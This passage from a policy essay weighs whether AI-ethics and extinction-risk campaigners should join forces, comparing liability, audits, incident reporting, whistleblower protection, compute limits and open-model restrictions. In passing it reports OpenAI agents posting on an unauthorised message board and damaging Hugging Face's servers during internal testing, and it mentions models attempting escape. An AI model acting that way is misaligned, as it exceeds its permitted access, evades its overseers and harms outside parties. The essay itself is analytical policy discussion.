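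Both camps also have opponents in common. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes more than two factions, including "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a more nationalist "tech right", which fears that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Parts of President Trump's base distrust the big AI companies. Both camps had reason to oppose the House of Representatives' 2025 attempt to override state AI laws, whatever their views on extinction. Neither camp can count on many voters. In Gallup's polls, only about half a per cent of respondents name AI or advancing computer technology as the most important issue, though many more say they are worried when asked about it directly.

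### Reasons to keep the causes apart

Some of the people most afraid of extinction from AI want to campaign on that risk alone. *Keep the Coalition Large*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers supporters who want to oppose AI art and robotic weapons as well as superintelligence. It argues that a ban on superintelligence needs support from people who disagree about nearly everything else, and that each extra demand would drive some of them away. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments saw each other as terrible threats, but they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow because both feared nuclear war.

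Adding demands could quickly shrink support for a ban. To take invented figures, if 60 per cent of voters favoured one and each of three further demands put off a fifth of the remaining supporters, support would fall to about 31 per cent. But a demand can also attract people. Jobs were a more persuasive theme than extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, so a campaign that mentioned jobs might gain more supporters than it lost. The essay encourages people who care about other causes to pursue them separately.

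Gabriel Alfour designed a lobbying campaign for ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that policy experts warned him politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction, and some advised him to raise "current issues" instead. He ignored them, and says that in little more than a year ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom backed its campaign for binding regulation. These are the campaign's own figures, and a politician risks little by supporting a campaign when there is no bill to vote on. The figures are still good evidence that campaigners can raise extinction directly, without starting from present harms such as deepfakes.

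Money may make an alliance harder. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and to spend some of their wealth on AI safety politics. Only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to receive it. He warns that giving too visibly to too few groups will provoke a backlash, and wants donors to build up a wider range of them. A group that campaigns against the AI companies might hesitate to join a coalition that depends on wealth from their shares, even if the donors attached no conditions.

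Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that has long worked through closed meetings and long technical blog posts, largely leaving the public out by design. The article suggests that established advocates may have to give up some control over their message to win broad support. Some newcomers would presumably care more about jobs or children than about extinction, and would expect the movement to work on those issues.

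Critics on the other side fear that a "safety" agenda would absorb and neglect their concerns. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagines a woman whose job application a computer rejects for reasons connected to her sex or race. The software works as its makers specified, and no hacker has tampered with it. The employer gives no reason, and the proof of discrimination she would need to get redress is hidden inside the system, so she may never learn that she has grounds for complaint. Deepak P. thinks a movement that concentrates on visible failures could certify such software as safe. He fears that companies would use the label to make racist policing software, or systems that hold down gig workers' wages, look acceptable.

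His remedy is transparency about the code and training data, the system's objective, and the reasons for each decision. He writes that the safety debate has hardly touched on any of these. That was a fair complaint about the government initiatives of 2023, but he overlooks the large amount of safety research on explaining what happens inside a model. Most of that research produces explanations for engineers, though, and the woman who didn't get the job also needs one.

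Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of safety would include her case, but they accept that some important questions about AI have little to do with reducing harm. These include who may legitimately hold power over others and what justice requires for people a system has already wronged. Even if a police force's facial recognition were accurate, secure and equally reliable for every race, citizens could still object to being watched. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a merger on their terms would therefore leave out part of AI ethics.

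### Six policies compared

The choice between one agenda and two depends partly on whether the same laws would serve both.

| Policy | Effect on present harms | Effect on existential risk | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Deters developers through the smaller accidents that come first | Immunity in return for safety measures would hurt victims |
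| Independent audits | Can uncover bias and dangerous advice | Can uncover dangerous abilities and weak security | A pass on one may create false confidence about the other |
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns across many small cases | Reveals near misses | A high threshold leaves out most present harms |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes harm that a company hides | Exposes hidden test results and poor controls | Very little |
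| Limits on computing power | Do little about discrimination | Slow the most powerful models | May protect the companies already ahead |
| Restrictions on open models | Make some abuse harder, but also outside scrutiny | Keep a dangerous model from spreading | Concentrate power in a few companies |

Whistleblower protection is the easiest policy for the two agendas to share. An engineer who finds that her company has hidden a test result needs the same protection whether the test was for racial bias or for a model's attempts to escape. But lawmakers can draw the protection too narrowly. California's SB 53 mainly covers reports of catastrophic danger and violations of the law itself, so an employee who reported a biased product would have to rely on other laws.

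Incident reporting serves both purposes only if the threshold for reporting is low. In the Dutch affair, each family's case might have looked like an ordinary dispute over paperwork, and the discrimination became visible only when someone compared many cases. The warning signs at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face were also minor. An agent on an unauthorised message board had hurt nobody, but a regulator who had heard about it in May might have asked questions before July. A law that required reports only after 50 deaths would have covered neither case. With a low threshold, however, officials would receive many trivial reports and need enough staff to read them.

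One law can require audits for both loss of control and discrimination, but they need separate inspections. Auditors looking for signs of loss of control have to work on the developer's premises and see models before release, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal testing. Auditors looking for discrimination in hiring have to examine what happens at the employer, because the same software can produce fair results at one firm and unfair results at another. If the law funds only one kind of audit, the two communities will compete for the money.

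Liability works better for ordinary harms than for extreme ones. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help only up to a point, because insurers avoid losses on that scale too. Lloyd's of London, for example, doesn't cover the most severe cyberattacks by states. People who fear extinction therefore have reason to want both liability and rules that apply before a release. People who work on discrimination also have reason to want more than liability, because Deepak P.'s job applicant can't sue over something she doesn't know about.

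A limit on computing power would help people worried about superintelligence far more than people worried about present harms. Software is already used to predict who will commit a crime, cost an insurer money or mistreat a child. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points out that most of these applications use decades-old statistics, usually regression on a small number of handpicked facts. An ordinary laptop can run such a model, so a cap at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would not affect these models, though it might reduce the electricity that AI uses. For those who fear superintelligence, a cap could be the most valuable of the six policies because it would give researchers time to work on control.

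The two agendas conflict most sharply over who may have powerful models. Anyone can download an openly released model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. If such a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, even one release would be too dangerous. Restrictions would also help with some present harms, since people have used open image models to make sexual images of children. But outside researchers use open models to study bias without asking a company's permission, and Hugging Face needed one to analyse the attack on its servers.

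Licensing raises the same problem. A regulator can watch three licensed developers more closely than 300 unlicensed ones, but those three would face less competition, and a government that wanted to use AI for surveillance would have only three companies to pressure. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Naam (2026) regards concentrated power as the greatest risk from AI. He wants many competing models, some of them open, so that defenders have good tools and people can use one company's AI to check another's. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cyber defences, which would help against both criminals and escaped AI agents.

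Some critics suspect that the big companies talk about extinction to get such licences. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This answers the charge of bad faith well, but a sincerely proposed law can still create a monopoly. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by requiring licensed companies to give outside researchers access and to pass audits for discrimination as well as for dangerous abilities. They could also exempt smaller open models.

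Those conditions wouldn't satisfy everyone, because the right balance depends on how likely one model is to cause a catastrophe. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. Someone who already believes that will accept a good deal of concentrated power to prevent extinction, which someone who thinks the idea absurd will see as a harm with no benefit.
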